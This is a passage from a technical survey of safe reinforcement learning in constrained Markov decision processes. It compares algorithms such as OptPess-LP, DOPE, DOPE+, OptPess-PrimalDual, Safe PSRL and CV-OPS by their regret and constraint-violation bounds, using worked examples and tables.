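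Another primal-dual algorithm, by Arnob Ghosh, Xingyu Zhou and Ness Shroff, also achieves a positive violation of order $\sqrt K$. According to Stradi and his colleagues, its computing time per episode grows exponentially with the episode length.

| Algorithm | Planning work in each episode | What the agent must know | Measures bounded | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | Linear program with $S^2AH$ variables | Nothing further | Positive | $\sqrt K$ |
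| OptDual-CMDP (2020) | One unconstrained problem | $\rho$ | Signed | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptPrimalDual-CMDP (2020) | Policy evaluations | $\rho$ or an upper bound | Signed | $\sqrt K$ |
| OptAug-CMDP (2023) | Up to order $k^5S^2AH$ unconstrained problems | A strictly safe policy and its gap | Positive | $\sqrt K$ |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | Policy evaluations | $\zeta$ | Positive | $K^{0.93}$ |
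| CPD-PO (2025) | Policy evaluation and state-by-state updates | $\zeta$ | Positive | $\sqrt K$ |

### How many episodes break the limit

A bound on the positive violation also limits how many episodes can exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$ or more. If the bound is $CK^{\alpha}$ for some $\alpha<1$, then

$$\text{share of such episodes}\ \le\ \frac{C}{\varepsilon}\,K^{\alpha-1}.$$

For any fixed $\varepsilon$, this share tends to zero as $K$ grows. Reducing the bound tenfold takes a hundred times as many episodes when $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $10^{14}$ times as many when $\alpha=13/14$. A signed bound does not imply that the share tends to zero, and in the alternating example the share stays near one half.

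Episodes that exceed the limit by less than $\varepsilon$ can still be common. Müller and colleagues note that the agent can avoid most of these too by planning for a slightly stricter limit. If it lowers $\tau$ by an amount of order $K^{(\alpha-1)/2}$, the share of episodes that break the original limit at all goes to zero as $K$ grows. The stricter limit reduces the reward in every episode, which adds regret of order $K^{3/4}$ when $\alpha=\tfrac12$.

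Even then, the agent's final policy may be unsafe. An agent that exceeds the limit only in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has a positive violation of order $\sqrt K$, but if it stops after 10,000 episodes, its last policy exceeds the limit. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) draws this distinction and aims at guarantees for the final policy. The regularised method of 2024 has such a guarantee, since its proof bounds the error of each late policy. With a known model, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-10}$ updates to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. Lu and colleagues have since reduced this to about $\varepsilon^{-3.5}$ for discounted problems, after solving the first regularised problem accurately. The algorithm in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) combines regularisation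 with a safety margin that shrinks over time.

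## Zero violation when a safe policy is known

OptCMDP and the Lagrangian methods break the limit while they learn because they assume that uncertain costs are low. An agent that has to stay within the limit in every episode must assume that uncertain costs are high. If it also assumed that uncertain rewards were low, it would explore little, so the algorithms that achieve zero violation combine optimistic reward estimates with pessimistic cost estimates. They start from a policy $\bar\pi$ already known to be safe, with expected cost $c_0$ and Slater gap $\zeta=\tau-c_0$.

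An earlier algorithm, C-UCRL, which Liyuan Zheng and Lillian Ratliff published in 2020, assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. The agent can therefore compute exactly how often a policy will visit each state, and has to learn only the rewards and costs. According to Liu, Zhou and colleagues, C-UCRL satisfies its constraints with high probability throughout learning, and its regret over $T$ steps in a continuing process is of order $T^{3/4}$. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, handles unknown transition probabilities in episodic problems, and its regret grows only with $\sqrt K$. They adapted its mixture of optimism and pessimism from earlier work on constrained bandits.

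### Certifying policies

OptPess-LP uses the same Hoeffding radius for rewards, costs and each transition probability,

$$\beta_h(s,a)=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(16S^2AHK/\delta)}{\max\{1,n_h(s,a)\}}},$$

and adds a multiple of it to the estimated cost:

$$\bar c_h(s,a)=\hat c_h(s,a)+(1+SH)\,\beta_h(s,a).$$

This is the construction of OptCMDP-bonus with $S$ equal Hoeffding radii for the next states and the sign of the cost bonus reversed, and the value difference lemma gives the reversed conclusion. As long as the intervals hold, every policy satisfies

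$$V_{\bar c}^{\pi}(\hat P)\ \ge\ V_c^{\pi}(P).$$

A policy whose pessimistic cost is at most $\tau$ is therefore certified safe. The inequality has to hold for all policies at once, because a planner searching for the highest reward would otherwise tend to find policies whose cost it had underestimated.

In the early episodes the surcharges are so large that no policy may pass the test, not even $\bar\pi$. OptPess-LP plays $\bar\pi$ anyway, because the agent knows from elsewhere that it is safe. It continues until the data certify $\bar\pi$ with room to spare:

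$$V_{\bar c}^{\bar\pi}(\hat P)\ <\ \frac{\tau+c_0}{2}.$$

From then on, the algorithm chooses the certified policy with the highest optimistic reward. Each episode requires solving one linear program with about $SAH$ variables, as in OptCMDP-bonus.

The threshold is halfway between $c_0$ and $\tau$ because an agent that stopped as soon as $\bar\pi$ passed at $\tau$ might have no other certified policy to play. The remaining half of the gap lets the agent give small probabilities to actions that $\bar\pi$ never takes. An untried action has a very large surcharge, but the surcharge is weighted by the probability of taking the action, so a small enough probability always keeps the added cost within the gap.

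The number of episodes before the switch is limited. In each of them, the pessimistic cost of $\bar\pi$ exceeds its true cost by at least $\zeta/2$. Over $K'$ such episodes these differences add up to at most order $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK'}+S^3AH^4$, by the same summation of radii as for OptCMDP. Solving for $K'$ gives

$$K'\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{S^3AH^4}{\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\}}\Big).$$

With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a gap of 1, this is 1.6 trillion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

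The rule also uses $c_0$. The proof by Liu and colleagues needs only an upper bound on it, though a loose bound underestimates the gap. They add that an agent can do without even an upper bound.

### When the best policy fails the test

The regret proof for OptCMDP relied on $\pi^{*}$ always being a candidate, which made the planned reward at least as high as the true optimum. Pessimism removes this guarantee. When the limit reduces the achievable reward, the true cost of $\pi^{*}$ is exactly $\tau$, so any surcharge pushes its pessimistic cost above $\tau$. The surcharge shrinks but never reaches zero, so the agent may never be able to certify that $\pi^{*}$ is safe.

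Liu and colleagues get around this by mixing $\pi^{*}$ with the safe policy. Let $b$ be the pessimistic surcharge on the optimum,

$$b=V_{\bar c}^{\pi^{*}}(\hat P)-V_c^{\pi^{*}}(P),$$

and suppose for simplicity that $\bar\pi$ has no surcharge of its own. Consider a policy that tosses a biased coin before the episode and follows $\pi^{*}$ with probability $\gamma$ and $\bar\pi$ otherwise. Its pessimistic cost is $\gamma(\tau+b)+(1-\gamma)c_0$, which is at most $\tau$ as long as

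$$\gamma\le\frac{\zeta}{\zeta+b}.$$

As $b$ shrinks, the weight on the optimum approaches 1.

In the two-route example, the agent knows that the slow route has no hazard, so $\bar\pi$ is "always slow", $c_0=0$ and $\zeta=0.1$. Suppose again that the estimated hazard probability is 0.2. With a radius of 0.1, the agent plans as if the probability were 0.3. The half-and-half policy then has a pessimistic cost of 0.15, so $b=0.05$ and the policy's weight in the mixture is $0.1/0.15=\tfrac23$. The mixture takes the fast route one third of the time, at a true expected cost of 0.067. With a radius of 0.05, $b$ is 0.025 and the weight is 0.8, so the agent takes the fast route 40 per cent of the time, at a true expected cost of 0.08.

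| Radius $\beta$ | Fast trips needed (about) | Episodes needed (about) | Surcharge $b$ | Weight on the optimum | Probability of going fast | True cost | Reward lost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 720 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.067 | 0.167 |
| 0.05 | 740 | 2,200 | 0.025 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| 0.025 | 2,950 | 7,400 | 0.0125 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.089 | 0.056 |
| 0.01 | 18,400 | 40,500 | 0.005 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.095 | 0.024 |

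The table uses a single Hoeffding interval with a 5 per cent chance of error, as in the earlier calculations for OptCMDP. Before it has any data, the agent has to allow for a hazard probability of 1, so it goes fast only one time in ten. It takes the dangerous route least often when it has the least data, which is safer but slows its learning. It needs about 720 episodes to make the 185 fast trips that the optimistic agent makes in its first 185.

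Over a million episodes, this agent earns about 9,500 less than the best safe policy and never exceeds the limit. The agent with OptCMDP's planner earns about 9,600 more than the best safe policy but exceeds the limit by a total of 1,920. The reward lost through caution and the reward gained by exceeding the limit both come to about 5 units per unit of expected cost, which is the optimal Lagrange multiplier.

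The learner can't play the mixture because it does not know $\pi^{*}$, so the mixture appears only in the proof, though some algorithms for adversarial losses do play one. The mixture is not memoryless, because its actions depend on an earlier coin toss, but some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure in the estimated process. That memoryless policy is certified, so the policy the planner chooses has a planned reward at least as high.

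In the full proof, the switching rule allows $\bar\pi$ a surcharge of up to $\zeta/2$. The same calculation then gives a weight of $\zeta/(\zeta+2b)$.

### A larger reward bonus

The mixture has a lower reward than $\pi^{*}$, so the agent needs additional optimism to make up the difference. Ignoring whatever $\bar\pi$ earns, the planned reward of the mixture is at least $\frac{\zeta}{\zeta+b}$ times the planned reward of $\pi^{*}$. For this to reach the true optimum, it is enough that

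$$V_{\tilde r}^{\pi^{*}}(\hat P)\ \ge\ V_r^{\pi^{*}}+\frac{b}{\zeta}\,V_r^{\pi^{*}}.$$

The last term is at most $bH/\zeta$. Since $b$ is itself at most the expected sum of $2(1+SH)\beta_h$ along the episode, a larger multiple of $\beta_h$ in the reward bonus will cover it. Allowing for the safe policy's own surcharge, Liu and colleagues set

$$\tilde r_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+(1+SH)\Big(1+\frac{4H}{\zeta}\Big)\beta_h(s,a).$$

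The regret bound contains the factor $1/\zeta$ because, when the gap $\zeta$ is small, even a slight increase in the optimal policy's constraint cost forces the mixture to put a lot of weight on the safe policy. The bonus then has to offset a large loss in reward.

Without the larger bonus, pessimism could stop the agent from learning. Suppose the example has a third route, which the agent knows earns 0.45 and has a hazard probability of exactly 0.1. The agent can take this route every time and stay within the limit, but the half-and-half policy earns 0.5. At a radius of 0.1, the agent can certify only policies that take the fast route at most one time in three, which earns 0.33. It therefore chooses the third route, collects no more data about the fast one, and forever earns 0.05 less per trip than the half-and-half policy would. With a bonus of $5\beta$ on the fast route, a fast trip appears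 to earn 1.5, so taking it one time in three has a planned reward of 0.5. This is more than the third route's 0.45, so the agent keeps trying the fast route.

The formula in OptPess-LP is far more generous than this. With three states, two steps and $\zeta=0.1$, the bonus is $567\beta$.

The rest of the proof resembles the one for OptCMDP. The initial episodes contribute at most $H$ each to the regret. After that, the bonuses account for most of the difference between planned and actual reward, and they are now larger by a factor of about $H/\zeta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, OptPess-LP has zero violation and

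$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3}{\zeta}\sqrt{S^3AK}+\frac{S^3AH^5}{\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\}}\Big).$$

### Searching over models as well

Bura and colleagues combine the pessimistic costs with OptCMDP's search over transition models. Their algorithm DOPE, short for Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, solves

$$\max_{\pi,\;P'}\ V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}(P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{\bar c}^{\pi}(P')\le\tau,$$

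where $P'$ ranges over the plausible transition probabilities. Translated from their version, which minimises a cost, the estimates are

$$\bar c_h=\hat c_h+\beta_h+H\sum_{s'}\beta_h^P,\qquad \tilde r_h=\hat r_h+\frac{3H}{\zeta}\beta_h+\frac{H^2}{\zeta}\sum_{s'}\beta_h^P.$$

The confidence radii match those of OptCMDP up to logarithmic factors, with Bernstein intervals for the transition probabilities. The planning problem is again an extended linear program.

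The planner can choose a favourable model, including one in which hazards are rare, so the surcharge that makes the costs pessimistic has to cover the difference between the chosen model and the true one. Bura and colleagues bound the summed difference between the two sets of probabilities by $\sum_{s'}\beta_h^P$. This bound is too low by a factor of 2, because each model may be a full radius away from the estimate, on opposite sides. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Kihyun Yu and three colleagues, includes the missing factor when it quotes the surcharge. The surcharge that Bura and colleagues printed is still large enough. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so any probability that one next state gains, other next states lose, and the summed difference counts each shift twice. A shift changes the expected cost by at most $H$ times its size, so $H\sum_{s'}\beta_h^P$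 covers the difference between the models.

Searching over candidate models makes the agent less cautious than planning with a fixed model would. The true model is among the candidates, so the proof can evaluate $\pi^{*}$ in it, and the transition part of the surcharge counts once. The proof for OptPess-LP has to evaluate $\pi^{*}$ in the estimated model, where estimation errors may add to the surcharge. In the two-route example, the surcharge on the fast route is $4\beta$, the same size as the bonus in OptCMDP-bonus. A planner with a fixed estimate puts the cost of a fast trip at $0.2+4\beta$, but DOPE's planner can lower the hazard probability by $\beta$, which reduces the cost to $0.2+3\beta$.

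| Radius $\beta$ | Fast route, worst plausible hazard | Fast route, fixed estimate with surcharge | Fast route, surcharge and model search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.025 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The search recovers only a small part of the reward that the coarse surcharge gives up.

DOPE has no test for leaving the safe policy. It plays $\bar\pi$ for a fixed number of episodes,

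$$K_0=\tilde O\Big(\frac{S^2AH^4}{\zeta^2}\Big),$$

after which the planning problem has a solution with high probability. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a gap of 1, the formula gives 16 billion episodes, a hundredth of the figure for OptPess-LP. Bura and colleagues also checked that $\bar\pi$ is not the only solution at that point. There is always another that visits every state-action pair that $\pi^{*}$ visits, so the agent can continue to explore.

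With probability at least $1-5\delta$, DOPE has zero violation and

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3S\sqrt{AK}}{\zeta}\Big).$$

This is smaller than the leading term for OptPess-LP by a factor of $\sqrt S$. Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the smaller surcharge, while Bura and colleagues present double optimism as the key idea. The mathematics supports the first explanation, because replacing Hoeffding radii with Bernstein radii saves exactly this factor, and OptCMDP-bonus already had the same leading term as OptCMDP without searching over models.

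The theorem also omits a large term that does not grow with $K$. In the proof, this term is of order $S^4AH^9/\zeta^2$, compared with $S^3AH^5/\zeta^2$ for OptPess-LP when the gap is at most 1. For the problem with 100 states, DOPE's full bound becomes smaller than OptPess-LP's only after roughly $5\times10^{26}$ episodes. The proof is probably loose here, and the theory alone is a poor reason to prefer DOPE.

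### What happened in simulation

The simulations are a better reason. Bura and colleagues were the first to implement OptPess-LP, and they compared it with DOPE and OptCMDP in three small environments, averaging results over 20 runs.

- The first has three states in a circle and episodes of six steps. The agent can move on, which earns and costs nothing, or stay, which costs 1 and earns the number of the state. The limit is 3. (The paper calls the earnings a cost to minimise, but the problem would then be trivial.)
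- The second is the media player described earlier. The fast connection delivers a packet with probability 0.9 in each step and the slow one with probability 0.1.
- The third is a shop that can store six items. Each day for a week it decides how many to order, and it tries to maximise revenue while keeping its purchasing and storage costs within a budget.

In all three simulations, DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit, but OptCMDP did. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it played the safe policy, then grew on the order of $\sqrt K$. OptCMDP had less regret than DOPE in the media player and the shop, as expected of an algorithm that can break the limit. OptPess-LP did badly in all three simulations. It played the safe policy for long stretches, and its regret in the media player and the shop was still growing linearly when the simulations ended.

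The size of OptPess-LP's surcharge can explain this. The media player has 21 states and 10 steps, so each step adds $211\beta_h$ to the pessimistic cost. Even if the safe policy visited the same states in every episode and all estimates were exact, OptPess-LP could not leave the safe policy before about 25 million episodes. In the three-state environment it would take at least 130,000. The media player's buffer can change by at most one packet per step, so most of the 21 next states are impossible, but OptPess-LP adds the full radius for each of them. After many visits, DOPE's Bernstein radii are small for next states that the agent has never seen. In the three-state environment transitions are deterministic, so the variance part of the radii is zero and the rest shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

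Bura and colleagues concluded that optimism about rewards was not enough to balance the pessimism and that optimism about the model made the difference. Their experiments can't establish this, because DOPE differs from OptPess-LP in both the search and the radii. Testing a version of OptPess-LP with Bernstein radii would have separated the two effects.

The first environment also allowed a comparison with AlwaysSafe, an algorithm by Thiago Simão, Nils Jansen and Matthijs Spaan. It applies when the features relevant to safety can be separated from the rest of the process, which lets the agent derive a safe policy from a simplified model. AlwaysSafe uses OptCMDP's optimism and tightens the constraint with a heuristic. It has no regret guarantee. Neither of its two variants broke the limit in this comparison, but the regret of both grew linearly.

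For DOPE and OptPess-LP, the safe policy was the optimal policy under a stricter limit. The main text gives that limit as a fifth of the original, while the appendix gives a tenth for the first two environments. The experimenters computed the safe policy from the true model, which would not be available in practice.

They also varied the safe policy and found that less cautious ones led to somewhat lower regret, even though the theorem's bound grows as the gap shrinks. The proof requires only the ratio $\rho$, the reward that the safe policy gives up divided by its gap. Bura and colleagues replace the numerator by $H$ because the agent does not know it. A less cautious policy has a smaller gap but usually earns more, so the ratio need not rise. In the two-route example, a safe policy that goes fast a quarter of the time has half the gap of "always slow" and gives up half as much reward, so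 $\rho$ is 5 for both. In the three-state environment, every safe policy computed in this way gives up 3 units of reward per unit of gap. For safe policies of this kind, the $1/\zeta$ in the bounds therefore overstates the effect of a small gap. It is more accurate for a policy that is close to the limit and also earns little reward.

### A smaller surcharge

Yu and colleagues reduce the surcharge further. DOPE multiplies the error in the transition probabilities by $H$ at every step, which allows for the remaining cost to differ by $H$ between possible next states each time. It cannot differ that much throughout an episode, because the total cost lies between 0 and $H$ and so has variance at most of order $H^2$. By the law of total variance, this variance equals the expected sum of the variances that the individual transitions contribute. Allowing a variance of $H^2$ at each of $H$ steps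 gives $H^3$, which is too large by a factor of $H$. Bounding the sum directly therefore saves a factor of $\sqrt H$ after taking square roots.

Their algorithm, DOPE+, is DOPE with a new surcharge for transition errors. Leaving out terms that matter less after many visits, it is

$$8\sqrt H\,\varepsilon_h(s,a)\quad\text{instead of}\quad 2H\,\varepsilon_h(s,a),\qquad \varepsilon_h(s,a)\approx2\sqrt{\frac{S\ln(SAHK/\delta)}{n_h(s,a)}}.$$

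The new coefficient is smaller only for episodes of more than 16 steps.

Using $\varepsilon_h$ in place of the summed Bernstein radii also repairs a flaw in DOPE. The proof that DOPE can stop playing the safe policy after $K_0$ episodes assumes that surcharges never increase, but a Bernstein radius can increase. If a state-action pair has led to the same next state a thousand times and then leads to a different one, the estimated variance rises from zero. The quantity $\varepsilon_h$ depends on the data only through the number of visits, so it never increases.

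DOPE+ also caps the optimistic reward of each step at $1+\sqrt{\ln(SAHK/\delta)}$, whereas the bonuses in DOPE can be many times larger than any possible reward. With the cap, the planned reward may fall below the optimum. The proof therefore uses the mixture of $\pi^{*}$ and $\bar\pi$ to bound the total shortfall, instead of showing that there is none. The result is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}}{\zeta}+\frac{S^3AH^5}{\zeta^2}\Big),$$

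with zero violation, and the initial phase shrinks by a factor of $H$.

| Algorithm | Surcharge for transition errors | Episodes with the safe policy at the start | Same, for 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, $\zeta=1$ | Regret that grows with $K$ | Regret that does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $SH/\sqrt n$ | $S^3AH^4/\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\}$ | 1.6 trillion | $H^3\sqrt{S^3AK}/\zeta$ | $S^3AH^5/\min\{\zeta,\zeta^2\}$ |
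| DOPE | $H\sqrt{S/n}$ | $S^2AH^4/\zeta^2$ | 16 billion | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/\zeta$ | $S^4AH^9/\zeta^2$ |
| DOPE+ | $\sqrt{HS/n}$ | $S^2AH^3/\zeta^2$ | 800 million | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/\zeta$ | $S^3AH^5/\zeta^2$ |

All entries omit constants and logarithms, and the surcharges also omit terms that shrink faster. When the gap is comparable to $H$, the leading term for DOPE+ becomes $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$, only a factor of $\sqrt S$ above the lower bound for problems without constraints. For smaller gaps the factor $H/\zeta$ remains, and lower bounds are needed to determine how much of it is unavoidable.

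Yu and colleagues compared DOPE+ with DOPE in a modified version of the three-state environment, with episodes of 30 steps. Over 200,000 episodes, averaged over five runs, DOPE+ had less regret and neither algorithm exceeded the limit. The experiment is small, and it probably did not use the surcharge exactly as the theorem states it. One of the terms left out above is of order $10^4H^2S^2\ln^2(SAHK/\delta)/n$. With three states and 30 steps, this term would exceed 100,000 even after 200,000 visits, although no episode can cost more than 30. No policy would then pass the test, so the agent would play the safe policy throughout.

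### Later work

When expected cost per episode is limited and no episode may violate the limit, DOPE+ still appears to have the regret bound with the best leading term. Liu, Li and Yang also have a version of their 2026 algorithm for strict feasibility, which plans with the limit lowered by a fixed margin, but they measure signed violation, so single episodes may still exceed the limit. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* extends zero violation to problems with too many states to list, and its agent falls back on the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times.

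*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies a limit that applies at each step instead of to the whole episode. Whether an action is safe in a given state then does not depend on what happens in other branches of the process, so backward recursion can identify the safe actions. It cannot do this when the limit applies to the expected total.

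## Bounded violation when no safe policy is known

OptPess-LP and DOPE never exceed the limit because they start from a policy known to be safe. Often no such policy is available. If a strictly safe policy is only known to exist, the agent's first policy is a guess and may exceed the limit. The agent can still keep its total violation below a constant that does not grow with the number of episodes $K$.

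### A limit that starts too strict

The paper in which Liu and colleagues introduced OptPess-LP also contains OptPess-PrimalDual, a Lagrangian method for this case. In episode $k$ it plans for a stricter problem,

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}\le\tau-\epsilon_k,$$

with the safety margin

$$\epsilon_k=5H^2\sqrt{S^3A}\;\frac{\ln(k/\delta')+1}{\sqrt{k\ln(k/\delta')}},\qquad \delta'=\frac{\delta}{16S^2AH}.$$

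Apart from the logarithms, the margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$.

Only this margin is pessimistic. The cost estimates are optimistic, as in OptCMDP-bonus, whereas OptPess-LP raised them. In early episodes the margin may be so large that no policy meets the stricter limit. A linear program would then have no solution, but the Lagrangian always has a maximiser, so the agent still has a policy to play.

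The algorithm keeps a running total $\Lambda_k$ of planned cost above the stricter limit, and divides it by a growing number to get the multiplier:

$$\Lambda_{k+1}=\big[\Lambda_k+\tilde V_c^k+\epsilon_k-\tau\big]_+,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{\Lambda_k}{\zeta H\sqrt k}.$$

Each update includes $\epsilon_k$, so the multiplier rises faster than it would without a margin, and the agent becomes cautious sooner.

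Liu and colleagues truncate the estimated total cost at 0 and the estimated total reward at $H$. They assume in their proof that the agent's policy is optimal under these truncated totals, but the backward induction they describe doesn't include the truncation and can return a different policy.

### How the margins cancel the violation

The signed violation splits into the error of the planned costs and the planned excess. By the update rule, the planned excess adds up to at most the final running total minus all the margins:

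$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tau\big)\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-\tilde V_c^k\big)+\Lambda_{K+1}-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\epsilon_k .$$

The planning errors add up as they do for OptCMDP. Liu and colleagues bound them by $8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\ln(K/\delta')}$ plus terms that grow logarithmically.

The running total stays under control because a strictly safe policy $\bar\pi$ exists, even though the agent doesn't know it. At the current multiplier, $\pi_k$ is at least as good as $\bar\pi$, and rewards lie between 0 and $H$, so the planned cost of $\pi_k$ is at most $c_0+H/\lambda_k$. If $\lambda_k$ is above $4H/\zeta$, this is at most $c_0+\zeta/4$. Once the margin has fallen below $\zeta/2$, the update then changes the running total by at most

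$$\frac{\zeta}{4}+\frac{\zeta}{2}-\zeta=-\frac{\zeta}{4}.$$

The total therefore falls whenever it exceeds $4H^2\sqrt k$. Apart from whatever built up at the start, it is at most about $4H^2\sqrt K$ at the end.

The odd formula for the margin is $10H^2\sqrt{S^3A}$ times the derivative of $\sqrt{k\ln(k/\delta')}$, so the margins add up to at least $10H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\ln(K/\delta')}$, less a constant. This exceeds the sum of the planning errors and the running total, so the terms that grow as $\sqrt K$ cancel. The bound eventually falls below zero, which means that later caution makes up for the early violations.

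What remains is the start-up period before the margin falls below $\zeta/2$. It lasts

$$K_1=\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^4S^3A}{\zeta^2}\Big)$$

episodes, and the violation bound is of order $K_1(H-\tau)+H^2\sqrt{S^3AK_1}$, up to logarithms. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a gap of 1, $K_1$ is 1.6 trillion, the same as the initial phase of OptPess-LP. The bound is constant in $K$, but it would allow the largest possible violation in every one of those episodes.

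The margins also cost reward. A mixture that follows $\bar\pi$ with probability $\epsilon_k/\zeta$ and $\pi^{*}$ otherwise meets the stricter limit and loses at most $H\epsilon_k/\zeta$. Adding this up gives the leading term of the regret bound,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^3}{\zeta}\sqrt{S^3AK}+\frac{H^5S^3A}{\zeta^2}\Big).$$

The second term seems too small because the proof also contains a term of order $H^7S^{4.5}A^{1.5}/\zeta^4$, which is the square of the running total at the end of the start-up period, divided by $2\zeta H\sqrt{K_1}$.

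### A constant signed violation in the two-route example

Liu and colleagues define violation by summing the signed violations across episodes before taking the positive part, so safe episodes can still offset unsafe ones. For example, suppose the agent in the two-route example knows that the hazard probability is 0.2 and uses a mild margin of $0.5/\sqrt k$. With $\zeta H=0.2$, it takes the fast route whenever $\Lambda_k$ is below $\sqrt k$.

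| Episodes | Signed violation, no margin | Signed violation, with margin | Positive violation, no margin | Positive violation, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8 | 550 | 500 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.8 | 5,160 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 50,500 | 50,000 |

The margin removes almost all of the signed violation but almost none of the positive violation, because the agent still alternates between "always fast" and "always slow".

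The published margin is far larger. With three states, two actions, two steps and $\delta=0.05$, it starts near 500, although the limit is 0.1. An agent that knows the hazard probability would go fast on the first trip, then take the slow route for nearly 250 million trips before the multiplier fell to 5. The theoretical constant is therefore probably much larger than the actual violation, because the agent is most cautious in the episodes that contribute most to the constant. The agent loses about 124 million units of reward through this caution.

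The agent does not need to know a safe policy, but it does need to know $c_0$, which it uses only to scale the multiplier. The proof allows more error in the gap than the theorem does. If the agent overestimates the gap by some factor, the $4H^2\sqrt K$ term grows by that factor, but the margins are large enough to absorb the increase. With 100 states and 10 actions, the estimate could be more than 1,500 times too large and the terms in $\sqrt K$ would still cancel.

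### Sampling a model instead of searching for one

Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, keep the shrinking margins and the multiplier update but drop the optimism. Their algorithm, Safe PSRL, starts from a prior distribution over transition models and updates it by Bayes's rule. Before each episode, it samples one model from the current distribution and plans as if that model were true.

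Given the data, the sampled model has the same distribution as the true one. On average, then, the best reward within the stricter limit is the same in both, and this equality does the work that optimism does in the other proofs. The result is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Reg}(K)]\le\tilde O\Big(\frac{H^{2.5}}{\zeta}\sqrt{S^2AK}\Big),$$

with a signed violation whose expectation is bounded by a constant. Both expectations also average over the prior, so the theorem gives no guarantee for one particular process.

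Kalagarla and colleagues point out that the regret bound for Safe PSRL is smaller than that of OptPess-PrimalDual by a factor of $\sqrt{HS}$. This comparison overstates the advantage of Safe PSRL, because they assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The $\sqrt H$ comes from this assumption, which lets the agent pool its data across steps. They also assume that the agent knows $c_0$ and that every model the prior allows has some policy with a cost of at most $c_0$.

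Kalagarla and colleagues compared Safe PSRL with DOPE on the media player, with a buffer of 10 packets and 400,000 episodes. DOPE's regret grew almost linearly for a very long time, while Safe PSRL's settled into growth of order $\sqrt K$ much earlier. A few of Safe PSRL's first policies broke the limit. To avoid excessive pessimism, the experiment used margins 0.05 times those in the theorem. They also infer from a negative cumulative violation that the agent met the limit in almost all episodes, but a signed total can be negative even when many episodes break the limit. The media player is also a weak test of learning without a safe policy, because the cost is the use of the fast connection, so never using it is safe whatever the transition probabilities are.

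### Finding a safe policy first

A direct way to bound the positive violation is to spend some episodes looking for a safe policy and then run an algorithm that needs one. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) do this with CV-OPS, which works without being given a safe policy or the size of the gap.

The search is a game between two learning algorithms. The first chooses the policy for each episode and incurs a penalty for cost above the limits. The second sets the weight of each constraint to increase that penalty. Both are no-regret learners, meaning that over time they do almost as well on average as the best fixed choice. The first can't keep its penalty low by meeting one limit at the expense of another, because the second would shift weight to the neglected constraint. With a single constraint, the weight is fixed, and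 the search amounts to learning a low-cost policy.

Let $C_{i,j}$ be the cost observed for constraint $i$ in episode $j$, and $\tau_i$ its limit. The search stops after the first $n$ episodes for which

$$\min_i\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\tau_i-C_{i,j}\big)\;\ge\;2B_P\sqrt{n\ln n}+2B_D\sqrt n+8H\sqrt{2n\ln(1/\delta)} .$$

The left-hand side is the total slack on the tightest constraint. On the right, $B_P\sqrt{n\ln n}$ and $B_D\sqrt n$ are the regret bounds of the policy learner and its opponent, and the last term allows for randomness in the observed costs. The search therefore ends once the slack is at least twice what learning errors could account for, plus a margin for that randomness.

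The search must end because some policy leaves slack of at least $\zeta$ on every constraint, where $\zeta$ is now the largest value for which such a policy exists. The learners do almost as well, so the total slack grows roughly as $\zeta n$, faster than any term on the right side of the inequality. Stradi and colleagues bound the length of the search by order $(B/\zeta)^4$, where $B$ is the sum of the constants. The fourth power seems to come from a loose bound on the logarithm, since solving the inequality directly gives $(B/\zeta)^2$ times a logarithm.

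For a policy learner of the suggested kind, $B$ is of order $H^2S\sqrt A$. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a gap of 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the published bound is about $2.6\times10^{20}$ episodes, while the direct solution gives about $1.6\times10^{10}$.

The safe policy is then one of the $n$ policies played so far, chosen at random, so its expected cost is the average of theirs. CV-OPS estimates the safe policy's gap as the average slack minus an allowance for chance. With high probability, this estimate is no larger than the true gap and at least half of the best possible gap. The agent passes the safe policy and the estimated gap to S-OPS, an algorithm from the same paper that stays within the limits in every episode.

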